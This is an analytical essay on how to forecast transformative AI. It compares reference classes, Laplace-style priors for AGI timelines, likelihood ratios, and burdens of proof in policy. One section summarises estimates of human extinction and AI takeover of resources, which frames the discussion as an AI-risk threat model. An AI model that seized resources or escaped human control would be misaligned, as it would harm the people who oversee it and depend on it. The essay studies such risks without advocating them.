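When no reference class clearly fits, people can pick the one that gives the answer they already favor. Hanson proposed listing past predictions of unprecedented events. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson could guess the result in advance, and asked why the list shouldn't instead cover predictions by people whose names end in N.

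By 2010 Yudkowsky was calling such exchanges "reference class tennis". He pointed out that even the outcome wouldn't show who had reasoned well. If one laboratory's AI suddenly outgrew everything else, people would say it was like the origin of life. If the whole economy sped up, they would say it was like the adoption of farming, and if nothing happened, they would compare the excitement to a failed prophecy.

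This describes the three-way argument between taw, Hanson and Yudkowsky well, but it doesn't show that every choice of reference class is biased. A forecaster can choose the data first and accept an unwelcome result. David Roodman did this when he fitted a growth curve to world history and found explosive growth far more likely than he had hoped.

### Hanson's case for tested concepts

In 2005, Hanson responded by quoting Kahneman and Lovallo on people's readiness to call their own case unique. He didn't require identical cases, arguing that detailed forecasts are so often bad that even a crude comparison usually improves on them. He also argued that simple formulas often predict better than experts do.

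Yudkowsky accepted part of this a month later in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), a discussion on the same mailing list, where he agreed that forecasting from scenarios is prone to many kinds of bias. The evidence for comparisons also goes beyond homework. A commenter on the 2010 post cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which simple formulas generally beat experts on politics and foreign affairs, and experts devoted to one big theory did particularly badly. Yudkowsky wasn't surprised that the experts did badly, since they had little incentive to be accurate, but he wondered whether the formulas had been built with hindsight.

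In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky held a longer debate on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. It included Yudkowsky's *The Weak Inside View* (2008) and Hanson's *Abstraction, Not Analogy*. Hanson rejected the choice between superficial likenesses and deep causes. He argued that all reasoning uses abstractions, which keep some features of a thing and ignore the rest, and that the purpose determines which features matter. If a hammer and a mask have similar colors and textures, that matters a great deal to someone choosing wall art but is irrelevant to someone packing a tool kit.

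Hanson therefore wanted to judge abstractions by their track record. His own came from the economics of growth, and in the comments on *Whence Your Abstractions?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) he said thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. Yudkowsky relied on ideas such as "optimization" and "recursive self-improvement", which few other people had applied to anything. Hanson thought people should test new concepts on familiar matters first: "Far is just the wrong place to try new things."

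This is a sensible rule, but a concept's record is a good guide only while the causes behind that record still operate. Yudkowsky (2013) makes this point in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with an argument from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, but only while the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Fed tolerated more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers began to expect rising prices, and the old relationship shifted. Growth economists likewise tested their concepts on economies in which people did the research, so that record is weaker evidence about an economy in which AI does it.

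Yudkowsky's concepts have no comparable record. In *The Weak Inside View* he wondered how reasoning about causes had fared against extrapolating trends when the causes changed, and he couldn't think of a historical case. Computer chips come close, because their clock speeds rose for decades and then stalled in about 2004. Engineers had known since the 1970s that leaking current would become a problem as transistors shrank, and in its 2001 roadmap the industry warned that chipmakers could reach a barrier with no known solution as early as 2003. Yet in its 2005 roadmap the industry still aimed for clock speeds to rise by about 17% a year, and it cut that to about 8% only in 2007. Engineers understood what would end the trend and roughly when, but they had overcome many earlier obstacles and couldn't tell from that understanding whether they would overcome this one.

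Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less than they appeared to in their argument. Hanson saw a 25% to 50% chance that the series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before. They disagreed most about whether a single AI, written by programmers, would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of this below 1% and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

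### How different is too different?

Every event is unique if described in enough detail. A discussion on Less Wrong, *by what metric do you judge a reference class*, describes a friend called Josh, who is male, likes jazz, was born in Germany and has a freckle on his toe. Probably nobody else fits that whole description. Counting differences therefore can't show that a case has no precedent.

If calling something unprecedented were enough to rule out comparisons with past cases, every late project would have an excuse. Yudkowsky gives this objection to a character called Plato in *The Outside View's Domain*, a 2008 dialogue. Plato argues that death must lead back to life, as sleep leads back to waking. The other speaker objects that analogies become less reliable as the things compared become less alike. Plato replies that any software manager will then claim that his project is as unlike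 other projects as a cat is unlike a human.

Yudkowsky's condition avoids this problem because it compares differences. A new software project usually differs from earlier ones no more than they differ from one another. But the condition is easier to meet when the earlier cases vary widely, which helps Hanson somewhat. Farming and industry are extremely unlike each other, so AI may not be much more of an outlier among growth modes than they are.

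But a varied reference class also gives less precise predictions. Hanson's range of doubling times, based on farming and industry, already runs from three weeks to three months, and a forecaster who thinks AI is stranger than either should widen it further. At some point the range becomes too wide to be useful, but there is no sharp line at which AI becomes incomparable.

How much AI's differences from earlier technologies matter also depends on the question, as Hanson's hammer suggests, so it is too simple to say that AI as a whole has a precedent or lacks one. A company deciding whether to reorganize its offices around AI is much like a factory owner considering electric motors, but people trying to control machines more capable than themselves would have no such precedent.

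### What reasoning from causes assumes

Yudkowsky's *The Weak Inside View* sorts forecasting problems into three kinds. Where people understand every part precisely, they can calculate a result nobody has seen before, as engineers did with the path of the first Moon rocket. Where people repeat similar tasks and tend to be optimistic, as with homework, past cases are a better guide. Where the underlying causes have changed, he recommends imagining the process and drawing loose conclusions, and only when the considerations clearly favor one side.

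Yudkowsky's main example is Moore's Law, the trend by which computing power has doubled roughly every 18 months. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the trend past the point where a $1,000 computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky objects that human engineers produce the trend. If the engineers were themselves programs running on the latest chips, each doubling would take half as long as the one before (18 months, then 9, then 4.5 and so on), and computing power would become infinite after 36 months. He doesn't take this result literally and concludes only that progress should speed up.

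Even this conclusion assumes that something continues as before. Kurzweil extrapolated the number of doublings per year, whereas Yudkowsky extrapolates the relationship between engineers' work and the next improvement. He argues that it would be a strange coincidence if chips became much harder to improve just as AI took over the research. This is a reasonable default, but it is right only if thinking is what limits the pace of improvement.

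Suppose engineers now spend 12 of every 18 months thinking and 6 building and testing equipment. If they thought a million times as fast, a doubling would still take about six months, so progress would be three times as fast. If thinking took up 17 of the 18 months, progress would be almost 18 times as fast. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds in both cases, but the economic consequences would be very different.

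The choice of mechanism can matter more than the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor also reason from causes when they predict slow change, but they focus on how organizations adopt technology, while Yudkowsky focuses on research. Both sides could describe their process correctly and still disagree about the future, because the future depends on which process sets the pace of change.

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky said that a self-improving AI's progress would be either flat or explosive, depending on whether it passed a threshold. Hanson replied that the result seemed to depend on which inventions add ability and which speed up later inventions. A commenter on *Whence Your Abstractions?* added that Yudkowsky's concept of an "optimization process" was as broad as Hanson's concept of a singularity.

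People can also leave the right mechanism off their list. In 2008 Hanson expected the first human-level AI to be a software copy of a human brain, while Yudkowsky thought programmers were more likely to write it directly. Large language models fit neither description well, because companies train them on enormous amounts of text and nobody writes out the rules they use.

Still, causal arguments have a practical advantage over disputes about likeness. People who disagree can measure how much of chip development consists of thinking, but not whether AI is "really" more like farming or the origin of life. Yudkowsky's dialogue makes this point, but ends with Plato warning that two people who agree on a causal story may both be wrong.

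### The same premise in an argument about policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) share almost the same premise as Yudkowsky but use it to oppose restrictions on AI. They appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a probability must therefore be able to explain it. They see three ways a forecaster could convince a skeptic: past cases, a reliable theory, or personal judgement backed by a good record.

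Narayanan and Kapoor find no suitable past cases for estimating the risk of human extinction caused by AI. They say that how well past cases fit is a matter of degree, with coin tosses at one end and AI extinction far towards the other. Car insurers' estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which drivers they count, which is accurate enough for insurance. Political events are harder to match with past cases. A Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015, but Tetlock suggested that forecasters could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps to estimate whether anybody will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

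People who hold this view find no adequate theory either. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls with size. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.

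If AI has no usable precedent, forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

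Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show whom to believe, because scoring rules barely lower the scores of forecasters who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. They calculate that the first forecaster would need about a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of scoring better under one common rule, and about a trillion under another.

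Most of this difficulty comes from giving the two forecasters different questions. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule. About 1,000 would be enough if every event had a true probability below 1%, since about five of the events would happen while the second forecaster's figures would imply ten. With enough independent questions, researchers could therefore detect a general habit of exaggerating rare risks. But they still wouldn't know whether forecasters who are accurate about rare floods or bankruptcies are also accurate about AI, so the argument against track records depends mainly on the lack of similar cases.

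| | Yudkowsky | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Are any past cases similar enough? | No, for self-improving AI | No, for extinction caused by AI |
| Can anyone give a reliable number? | Not from past cases or from causes | No |
| Can reasoning about causes support a conclusion anyway? | Yes, a loose one if the considerations are lopsided | Not a probability that could justify restrictions |
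| What is the conclusion for? | Deciding what to expect | Deciding what governments may impose |
| Conclusion | Expect radical change | Do not restrict AI because of these estimates |

The two arguments differ in the third row, on what reasoning from causes can support without a tested theory. Their conclusions don't directly contradict each other, since someone could expect radical change and still think that a government needs better evidence before it bans anything. Showing that probabilities are unreliable also doesn't refute a warning that doesn't use them. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, but they praise its bluntness in giving no number.

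A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation, so it too needs a causal argument, which they promised for a later essay. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies should also have to help if the risk were high.

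*AI as Normal Technology*, their later work, offers the history of earlier technologies as a default for thinking about AI. This is consistent with the 2024 essay if the history is only a guide to how AI spreads. If it is also meant to show that people will keep control of AI, they are using it to judge the same risk for which they say no reference class exists.

Others take the lack of precedent as a reason to start from zero. *red teaming existential risk from ai* argues that any estimate of the danger from technology should begin at zero because the base rate of human extinction is zero. This argument still uses a reference class, the whole of human history, which contains no period in which machines were more capable than people. That record can't show that such machines are safe, just as a new aircraft's lack of crashes before its test flights can't show that it is safe to fly.

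### Naming and combining methods

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, proposed that people stop saying "outside view" and instead name the method they are using. He had noticed people using the term for forecasting from similar cases, extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing ideas that sound like science fiction. Studies that support one of these methods don't support the others, but the shared name makes them all seem well supported. Under his proposal, someone who says "on the outside view, AI is decades away" would have to say whether this comes from a survey, a trend or a feeling that the idea is too strange.

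This makes weak arguments easier to spot, but it doesn't help anyone choose between farming and electricity. One critic predicted that people would call everything "reference class forecasting" and keep picking the class they liked. Kokotajlo answered that the longer name at least prompts a listener to ask which class the speaker means and why it is the best one.

Another proposal is to use several reference classes and models together. *Multitudinous outside views* observes that if the choice of outside view is subjective, the exercise begins to look like "inside-views all the way down". With several views, no single choice decides the result. Suppose three methods put the chance of some AI milestone by 2040 at 5%, 20% and 60%. A forecaster who weights them 50%, 30% and 20% gets 20.5%, and one who reverses the weights gets 37%. These estimates differ by 16.5 percentage points, while those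 of forecasters who each trust a single method could differ by as much as 55.

The weights still depend on judgement. Election forecasters can set them by checking which polls were accurate in the past, but nobody has a series of past AI transitions to check against. Combining methods also can't remove an error that they share. If all three assume that people will go on doing most research, averaging them won't show what happens when AI does it. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) combines several classes to estimate the risk of extinction or takeover by AI, and says the work lacks the ideal theoretical grounding and that readers should adjust the results.

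Averaging the methods also assumes that they are rival answers to one question, and often they aren't. A forecaster could use trends in AI research to estimate when AI will be able to do most research, growth theory to estimate what that would do to output, and the history of electrification to estimate how quickly other industries would follow. Each comparison would apply to the part of the problem it resembles most. The first estimate would still be the hardest, because no earlier technology has taken over research from people.

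## How much evidence a forecast of transformative AI needs

Many people react to forecasts of transformative AI by saying that such a wild claim needs very good arguments. Karnofsky examined this burden of proof in 2021 and called it a reasonable first reaction, one he had once shared. He suggested that people usually have in mind a simple way of looking at the claim that makes it seem very unlikely. When a founder says that her startup will be the next Google, for example, listeners think of the huge number of startups that were not. They give her claim a low prior probability, meaning its probability before they consider specific evidence, and she then has to show what makes her company different. She can use probability theory to calculate exactly how strong her evidence must be, but only after somebody has chosen the prior.

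### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.25 (20/80). The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

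Suppose 1% of the ducks on a lake belong to a rare species, and a birdwatcher is 20 times as likely to report a rare duck when looking at one as when looking at a common duck. After a report, the odds that the duck is rare are 1/99 × 20, or about 0.2. That is a probability of 17%, so the duck is still probably common even though the birdwatcher is good.

Karnofsky's boldest claim is that there is a 15 to 30% chance that this is the "most important century". He means that people will soon stop being the main force in world events, and perhaps that whatever replaces them will found a stable civilization across the galaxy. The simplest objection is that there are many centuries and most can't be the most important. Humans have existed for 50,000 to 5 million years, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, so the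 prior for any one of them is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

Raising a probability from 1 in 100,000 to 15% requires a likelihood ratio of about 17,600, while starting from 1 in 1,000 requires about 176. The required ratio therefore changes a hundredfold depending on whether we count our ancestors of five million years ago as human, a question that seems to have nothing to do with AI.

A longer future makes the prior even lower. If civilization lasts for billions of years, it will span tens of millions of centuries, so each has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of being the most important. Karnofsky replies that we would then be living very near the beginning, when a galaxy-wide civilization would have to start. He supposes that it will start in the next 1,000 centuries, or that it has a 10% chance of starting in the next 100. Either way, the chance that it starts in any given century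 of that period is about 1 in 1,000.

He also argues that this century is unusual in ways that have nothing to do with AI. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and he estimates that it can't keep growing at the present rate for more than about 80 more centuries. Someone who expected the great change to come in one of those 80 centuries, but had no idea which, would start from a probability of 1 in 80 and need a ratio of only 14. All these priors spread the probability evenly over a set of centuries, but each uses a different set.

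A claim with a tiny prior probability is not always hard to establish. Suppose a woman tells a new colleague that her phone number ends in 48213. Before she spoke, the chance of those five digits was 1 in 100,000, yet the colleague believes her at once. She would almost certainly give those digits if they were right. If they were wrong, she would have to make a mistake or lie, and also happen to choose 48213 out of 100,000 possibilities. Her statement therefore has a likelihood ratio in the millions.

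An announcement that the present age is decisive is much weaker evidence, because people have announced this in many ages and would do so whether or not it was true. Better evidence would be something people would be unlikely to see in an ordinary century. Karnofsky says no field of experts studies these claims, so there is no expert consensus for or against them. Anyone who wants a likelihood ratio therefore has to estimate it.

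Karnofsky also objects that some skeptical rules are too general. Somebody will presumably live in the most important century, and a rule against believing that you do would mislead them. But a rule that is wrong in only one century out of 1,000 is very accurate, so his objection is a reason not to ignore further evidence, but not a reason to avoid starting from a low prior.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

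Transformative AI could arrive this century without making this the most important century. One reader of the essay asked how many more revolutions as large as the Industrial Revolution might follow. If there were ten, the chance that this century's revolution was the most important might fall tenfold, but people today would have almost as much reason to prepare for it. Karnofsky agreed that the two claims are different and had given them separate probabilities.

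For transformative AI alone, he takes his priors from a report by Davidson, who also wrote on explosive growth. The ratios in this table follow from the two men's figures:

| Claim | Prior | Karnofsky's estimate | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important century | 1 in 100,000 | 15% | 17,600 |
| Most important century | 1 in 1,000 | 15% | 176 |
| Transformative AI by 2036 | 8% | just over 10% | 1.3 |
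| Transformative AI by 2060 | 13% | 50% | 6.7 |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 20% | two thirds | 8 |

A ratio of 8 is modest, less than half the strength of the birdwatcher's report. The priors in the last three rows are for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Karnofsky notes that AI could transform the world without being fully general, so the right priors for transformative AI may be higher and the ratios lower.

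The two claims are connected, though. Karnofsky gives at least a 50% chance that transformative AI would soon end humanity's role as the main force in events, and at least a 50% chance that whatever took over could then build a lasting galactic civilization. Multiplying both 50% figures by his two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100 gives about 17%, near the bottom of his range. If he had used the 20% prior for AI by 2100 instead, the result would have been 5%, which is 50 times the prior of 1 in 1,000.

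These numbers are inconsistent with one another. Someone who keeps the 1 in 1,000 and accepts both halves has to put the probability of transformative AI by 2100 at 0.4%. Someone who keeps the 1 in 1,000 and the 20% has to believe that such AI would have only a 1 in 200 chance of leading to a galactic civilization. The second position is reasonable for someone who doubts that anything will ever spread across the galaxy, but it is no reason to doubt that AI will transform the economy.

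### From sunrises to AGI

The 20% comes from an attempt to forecast AGI while knowing almost nothing about AI. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop. Every year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI research and whether it has produced AGI. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

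The method begins with the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how sure you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know about it is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, amounts to adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. After three real sunrises, the chance of another is four in five.

By the end of 2020, researchers had tried and failed to build AGI for 64 years. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year, and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

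Davidson rejects this result because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten years. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%. Anyone in 1956 could have known that ambitious research projects rarely succeed right away.

The remedy is to start with a lower chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/N, the imaginary record contains one success and N − 1 failures. After n real years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + n). To find the chance of failing for m more years, multiply the chances of failing in each:

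(N+n−1)/(N+n) × (N+n)/(N+n+1) × … × (N+n+m−2)/(N+n+m−1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (N+n−1)/(N+n+m−1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

m/(N + n + m − 1)

With n = 64 and m = 16, Laplace's choice of N = 2 gives 16/81, or 20%. Davidson's preferred N = 300 gives 16/379, or 4.2%. The formula gives a 50% chance of success within the first N − 1 years.

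Under this formula, the failures since 1956 are strong evidence only against the view that success would come quickly. With N = 1,000, the chance of success in 16 years would be 1.6% if nobody had ever tried, and it is 1.5% after 64 failures. Davidson concludes that anyone who gives AGI by 2036 a probability much below 5% must be relying mainly on a belief that it was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

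### Where N comes from

Everything now depends on N, and Davidson chooses it by comparing AGI with four reference classes:

| Reference class | Evidence | Chance in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | At least 1/3,000, cautiously 1/300, optimistically 1/50 |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten, with fewer than 0.5 expected to succeed within ten years | Below 1/100 |
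| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two in history, adjusted for the faster pace of recent progress | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Chance that somebody solves an open one in a given year | About 1/170 |

Davidson considers the first class the most relevant, although a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed. The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least. Unlike new roads, AGI has no reference class that both resembles it closely and has good data. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from the figures by a factor of three or more. The preferred range for N gives an 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036 when N is 100 and a 1.5% chance when N is 1,000.

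A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same prior should then work for other technologies in these classes, such as mind reading or a cure for aging. The second class partly checks for this problem. With N = 300, a new field has about a 3% chance of success in its first decade, so ten new fields would be expected to produce about 0.3 transformative technologies in that time, which seems believable. With N = 50, the expected number would be 1.7, which would imply that the world had changed beyond recognition several times since 1956.

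In a response to *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a Less Wrong explanation of the model, another critic denied that a "first trial" is a well-defined event with a sensible probability, and called the prior useless. It's true that nobody could have built AGI in 1957 by luck. Davidson therefore tried models in which researchers must first achieve several independent things. If these models give the same 25% chance of success within a century, they put a much lower chance on the early years and a slightly higher one on the later years. The 4.2% rises to 5.4% with two requirements and 6.9% with a hundred.

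That result holds only for someone with no idea how many requirements are left. If three independent requirements were known to remain in 2020, and Laplace's rule gave each a 20% chance of being met by 2036, the chance of meeting all three by then would be 0.8%. Knowing how much work remains can matter more than the choice of N, and the person in isolation doesn't know how much remains.

### Counting effort instead of years

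A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson's second version therefore treats each 1% increase in total researcher-years to date as one attempt. Percentages make sense if AGI might need anywhere from a thousand researcher-years to a billion, because another thousand would then matter a great deal early on but hardly at all later.

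Davidson assumes that research effort in a typical field grows by 4.3% a year. The number of AI papers had been increasing by about 11% a year, so each year of AI research counts as about 2.5 times as many attempts as a year in a typical field. The 64 years of failure then count as roughly 160 years, and the 16 years to come as roughly 40. Putting these into the formula with N = 300 gives 40/499, or 8%, twice the original estimate. Faster growth gives more weight to both past failures and future attempts, but when N is large, the future attempts affect the estimate more.

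The third version counts increases in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. Davidson assumed that computing would become 100 times cheaper between 2020 and 2036, and that the most expensive training run would cost between $100 million and $100 billion, up from about $4.6 million for GPT-3. Together, these changes would multiply the computing power used in training by 2,000 to 2 million. The central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises to about 15%.

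Part of this rise comes from a later start date. For computing power, Davidson gives half the weight to counting only from when developers could afford to run something as powerful as a human brain, which excludes most of the failures. The start date matters much less for calendar years. With N = 300, starting in 2000 gives 4.8%, starting in 1956 gives 4.2%, and starting in 1650, when philosophers began trying to describe reasoning with symbols, gives 2.3%. The start date changes only n, and adding a few dozen years to a denominator of 379 makes little difference.

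People have arguably been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and starting from that date cuts the estimate to 0.2% when every year counts equally. Because technology changed very slowly for most of that time, Davidson weights each year by its economic growth, technological progress or population. The seven thousand years before 1956 then count as only 139 to 220 modern ones, and the estimate returns to about 3%.

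Davidson combined the three versions with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and got a probability of AGI of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Less favorable choices gave 1% by 2036 and 5% by 2100, and more favorable ones gave 18% and 35%. Karnofsky's estimate of two thirds by 2100 would need a likelihood ratio of 8 with the 20% prior, 38 with a prior of 5%, and less than 4 with a prior of 35%.

### The same method in 2026

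These figures are more than five years old. If 2026 ends without AGI, then n = 70 and m = 10, and the calendar version with N = 300 gives 2.6% for AGI by 2036. Davidson calculated in 2021 that the combined estimate would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if there was no AGI by 2025.

This fall happens mostly because fewer years are left before 2036, and pessimism has little to do with it. The person in isolation has learned only of six more failures, and the formula gives 4.2% for the 16 years after 2026, the same as it gave for the 16 years after 2020.

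That person would find the news about computing power more surprising. At the 4.2-fold yearly growth that CeSIA reports, the computing power used in training would have reached the lower of Davidson's two increases for 2036 in less than six years, and would reach the higher one by about 2031. In the version that counts computing power, these years therefore contained far more attempts, and far more failures, than a cautious forecaster expected.

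Everyone who wasn't in isolation has much better evidence, including AI's recent proofs of famous conjectures. The method provides a prior, which this evidence should change. Suppose somebody in 2020 would have given a 10% chance to such proofs by 2026 if AGI was coming this century, and a 2% chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 5, which raises a prior of 20% to 56%. If they had instead said 10% and 8%, the ratio would be 1.25 and the prior would rise only to 24%. A skeptic can reasonably prefer the second pair, because computers were playing superhuman chess long before they could do most office work. Someone who prefers the first pair disagrees with the skeptic about how closely mathematics is connected to everything else.

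The method also requires a clear answer each year to whether AGI has been built. In 2021 hardly anyone disputed that it hadn't. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued in the magazine *Noema* that the leading chatbots already were AGI because they could handle so many subjects and kinds of task. By that looser definition, the attempts to build AGI have succeeded, so there is nothing left to forecast.

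AI that meets Davidson's definition does not appear to exist yet. The forecasters on both sides of the November 2025 article in Asterisk placed it in the future. American unemployment was also still low in May 2026, though slow adoption could hide the arrival of such AI for a while.

The critic on Less Wrong had accepted the yes-or-no simplification, apart from quibbles about degrees of "AGI-ness". Those quibbles are now a serious problem for the method, because two careful people can report different values of n if AI masters mathematics in one year, programming in another and management much later. A forecaster could avoid this by choosing a narrower event, such as the first year in which AI does most AI research without help, but would then need reference classes for that event.

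### Reference classes for catastrophe

A burden of proof also applies to claims about what advanced AI would do. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), collected reference classes for two outcomes of superhuman AI: human extinction, and AI taking over resources that people would otherwise control. These are the estimates for the first 50 years:

| Reference class | Extinction: range | Extinction: average | AI's share of resources: range | AI's share of resources: average |
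|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | near 0 to 50% | 6% |
| Other supposed threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% | – | – |
| Earlier technologies | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% | 1.3 to 18% | 14% |
| AI systems so far | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% | 34 to 69% | 31% |
| Serious defects in products | near 0 to 59% | 2.3% | – | – |
| Governments and corporations | – | – | 5 to 50% | 20% |

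Freitas-Groff concludes that the prior for extinction by 2070 could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the prior for AI's share of resources anywhere from 5% to 60%. One entry must be wrong, because estimates of 34% or more can't average 31%.

The rate in the first row depends heavily on which species are included in the class, even though the extinction data stay the same. About half of all species of very large animals, including mammoths and giant sloths, died out soon after humans reached their habitats. If humans are the only case of a newly intelligent species, the rate is 50%. But other great apes are intelligent too, and none of them seems to have wiped out another species. Dividing that 50% by the eight species of great ape gives 6%, and dividing it by the some 450 species of primate gives 0.1%.

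The row for earlier technologies has a different weakness. The observed rate of extinction is zero, so Freitas-Groff uses a relative of Laplace's rule that adds half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival to the record. All of the estimated risk comes from that imaginary half-extinction. The rule gives a 6% chance that the next invention will be fatal after seven harmless ones, and a 0.6% chance after 80. The result therefore depends on whether one counts broad categories of dangerous technology or individual inventions.

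### Whether averaging makes sense

Freitas-Groff weights the reference classes by how informative they seem and averages them in two ways. The ordinary weighted average gives a 3.75% risk of extinction within 50 years. The geometric average, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root, gives 0.03%. It is so much lower because very small numbers pull a geometric average down more. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while the geometric average is about 0.1%.

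This choice greatly changes the burden of proof. Showing that extinction was as likely as not would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of 26 when starting from the ordinary average, and about 3,100 when starting from the geometric average.

An ordinary average is exactly right in some situations. Suppose a factory has an old machine that makes 10% of its parts faulty and a new one that makes 2% faulty. If there is a 30% chance that a part came from the old machine, the chance that it is faulty is 4.4% (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%). The average works here because the part came from one machine or the other, and the weights are the probabilities of each.

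Like the baker's shop, AI belongs to several classes at once. It is a technology, a product and perhaps a new kind of intelligent agent. The weights then measure how much AI resembles each class, and no theorem turns resemblance into probability. The logic of the factory applies again if each class is treated as a hypothesis, such as "AI is about as dangerous as earlier technologies", and weighted by how likely it is to be true. The ordinary average is then the right one, but the weights must change as evidence arrives.

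Davidson explains why with a button that may make a sound. Each press has a 50% chance of making a sound under one theory and no chance under the other. Someone who gives each theory half the weight must put the chance of permanent silence at 50%. But if the weights never change, each press has a 75% chance of silence, and three silent presses in a row have a 42% chance. Three silent presses can't be less likely than permanent silence, so the person has to trust the second theory more after each silent press.

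The same updating matters for AGI forecasts. If someone starts with equal weights on first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 9.5% with fixed weights and 5.4% with weights updated after each year without AGI. The second figure is lower because the most optimistic rule did worst and had lost most of its weight by 2020.

Davidson could update the weights because every rule had given a probability to the observed 64 years without AGI. The catastrophe classes cannot be tested this way yet, because nobody has seen what superhuman AI does to the people around it, so their weights still rest on intuition. Freitas-Groff reduces the weight of near-duplicates, which stops anyone from moving the average by listing the same comparison several times, but deciding which comparisons are duplicates also takes judgement.

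Freitas-Groff has a fair answer to the complaint that this is reference class tennis, which is that putting the classes side by side lets readers see which ones a high or low estimate depends on. Only the comparison with intelligent species gives a risk above 10%, apart from product defects, where the highest figures count faults far milder than extinction. Someone who expects catastrophe is therefore relying on AI being more like the arrival of humans than the arrival of a new technology. Freitas-Groff leans slightly towards thinking that the species figures are too low for AI, since AI might improve itself, but notes that they might be too high because people may get to design AI, whereas mammoths had no influence over what humans were like.

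## Who must justify their position when policy depends on it

Prior odds and likelihood ratios help people decide what to believe about AI, but governments and companies often have to decide what to do before anyone has settled what to believe. In these decisions, the side with the burden of proof has to justify its preferred course of action, and if it can't, the other course goes ahead.

A practical burden can be much heavier than an evidential one. A walker who is 95% sure that a mushroom is edible should believe it is, but she still shouldn't eat it, because a mistake could kill her and she loses almost nothing by skipping a snack.

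### Standards that depend on the cost of errors

In court, the burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence falls short, and the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be. Someone suing over an unpaid bill usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

The usual explanation is that the errors have different costs. If a wrongful conviction costs c and a wrongful acquittal costs a, a court that wants to keep the expected cost low should convict when the probability of guilt is above

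c/(c + a)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

Lawmakers also choose who has the burden of proof. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug must first show the Food and Drug Administration that it is safe and effective. For a dietary supplement, the agency generally has to show that the product is unsafe before removing it from sale.

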